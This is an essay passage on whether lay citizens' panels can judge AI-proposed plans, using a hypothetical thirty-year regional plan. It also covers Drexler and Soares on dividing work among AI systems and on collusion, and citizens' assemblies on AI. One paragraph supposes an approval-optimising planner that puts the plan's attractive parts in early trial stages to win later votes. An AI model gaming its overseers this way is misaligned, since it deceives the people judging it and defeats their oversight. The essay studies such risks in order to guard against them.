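### A plan for one region

Suppose an AI system proposes a thirty-year plan for a region of 400,000 people whose factories are closing. Automated firms would do most office, warehouse and factory work. Residents would work 20 hours a week, mostly in care, repair and teaching. By the last year, a fund would pay each resident 6,000 euros annually from the firms' profits. The region would build three compact towns, and 60,000 villagers would gradually move into them. Fifteen residents meet over three weekends to decide whether the region should adopt the plan.

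| The panel's question | Who could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is a shorter working week worth giving up village life? | The panel |
| May the region force anyone to move? | The panel |
| Should residents, the government or the firms control the fund? | The panel |
| Will the three building sites flood? | Checkers the panel trusts |
| What happens to the payments if profits grow more slowly? | Checkers the panel trusts |
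| Did the planner leave out a cheaper way to keep the villages? | Checkers the panel trusts, though they may miss it too |
| Will people still find the new jobs worthwhile after twenty years? | Nobody beforehand |
| What will children born in the new towns want when they grow up? | Nobody beforehand |

Who sits on the panel matters, even though the panel's own questions are about values. Villagers make up 15 percent of the population, so a random panel of 15 would include about two on average, and none about 9 percent of the time. The organisers should reserve places for villagers, who have the most to lose.

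The question about profits shows why the panel needs checkers. If the planner assumed that profits would grow by 5 percent a year but they grew by only 4 percent, the final payment would be about 4,500 euros instead of 6,000. Anyone can understand this once it has been calculated. But the panelists can't tell which growth rate is realistic, and they might not know that the promise depends on a growth rate.

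The panel could respond to the unanswerable questions by approving only the first five years. It might allow one town, make every move voluntary, and require a new panel to vote on the second. Even if every move is voluntary, families may have to leave if half their village goes and the school closes, so the panel would need to insist that the region keep the school open during the trial, and accept the cost.

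A planner that optimised for approval could also exploit the stages. It might put the houses with gardens in the first five years and the crowded blocks in the twentieth year. The trial would go well, and the next panel would have good reason to approve a second town that was much less pleasant. The first panel should therefore ask that the trial include some of the plan's least attractive parts.

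### Optimists and pessimists

Optimists can argue that people only have to say what they want and judge a contest between systems that know as much as the planner does, without matching the planner's intelligence themselves. More capable AI would bring better critics as well as better planners. Drexler adds that deliberately making the systems different can almost guarantee that they fail to collude. If the plan's steps are also small and reversible, people can make some mistakes without disaster.

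Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, replied to Drexler that dividing the work among separate systems doesn't avoid the hard part. Either the systems lack what makes intelligence powerful and are of little use, or one of them has it and people still have to control that system. A pessimist about lay panels could add that once a planner is much better at predicting people than people are at checking plans, their approval mainly shows that the planner knows what they will approve. AI systems used to critique the plans may share the planner's blind spots if their training was similar, even without colluding. Language models already share a bias in favour of AI.

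For plans well beyond expert level, the pessimists currently have the better evidence. Debate helps, but judges remain unreliable even on simple factual questions. The findings on lay panels therefore don't show that ordinary people could judge such plans, though panels could still judge a plan's aims and set conditions on it. The optimists are more convincing about plans that experts can still follow, and about small steps whose results people can see for themselves.

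### What citizens' assemblies on AI should decide

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides the work in a similar way. Assemblies should say what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They should set limits on emergency action in advance, so that officials can respond quickly within them. After an emergency, they should review whether institutions acted legitimately. They should not diagnose technical incidents, because diagnosis requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share.

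This is sensible, but the review would involve more than values. If officials shut down a system because another AI system judged it dangerous, an assembly would need to know whether the officials had good reason to trust that judgment. Limits set in advance help only if somebody has foreseen roughly what kind of emergency might occur.

Landemore's proposed worldwide assembly would have a harder job, since it would decide how fast the most powerful AI should develop. Its members could say how much risk they would accept in return for better medicine, for example, but they could not work out for themselves how large the risk is, and the experts advising them would probably disagree.
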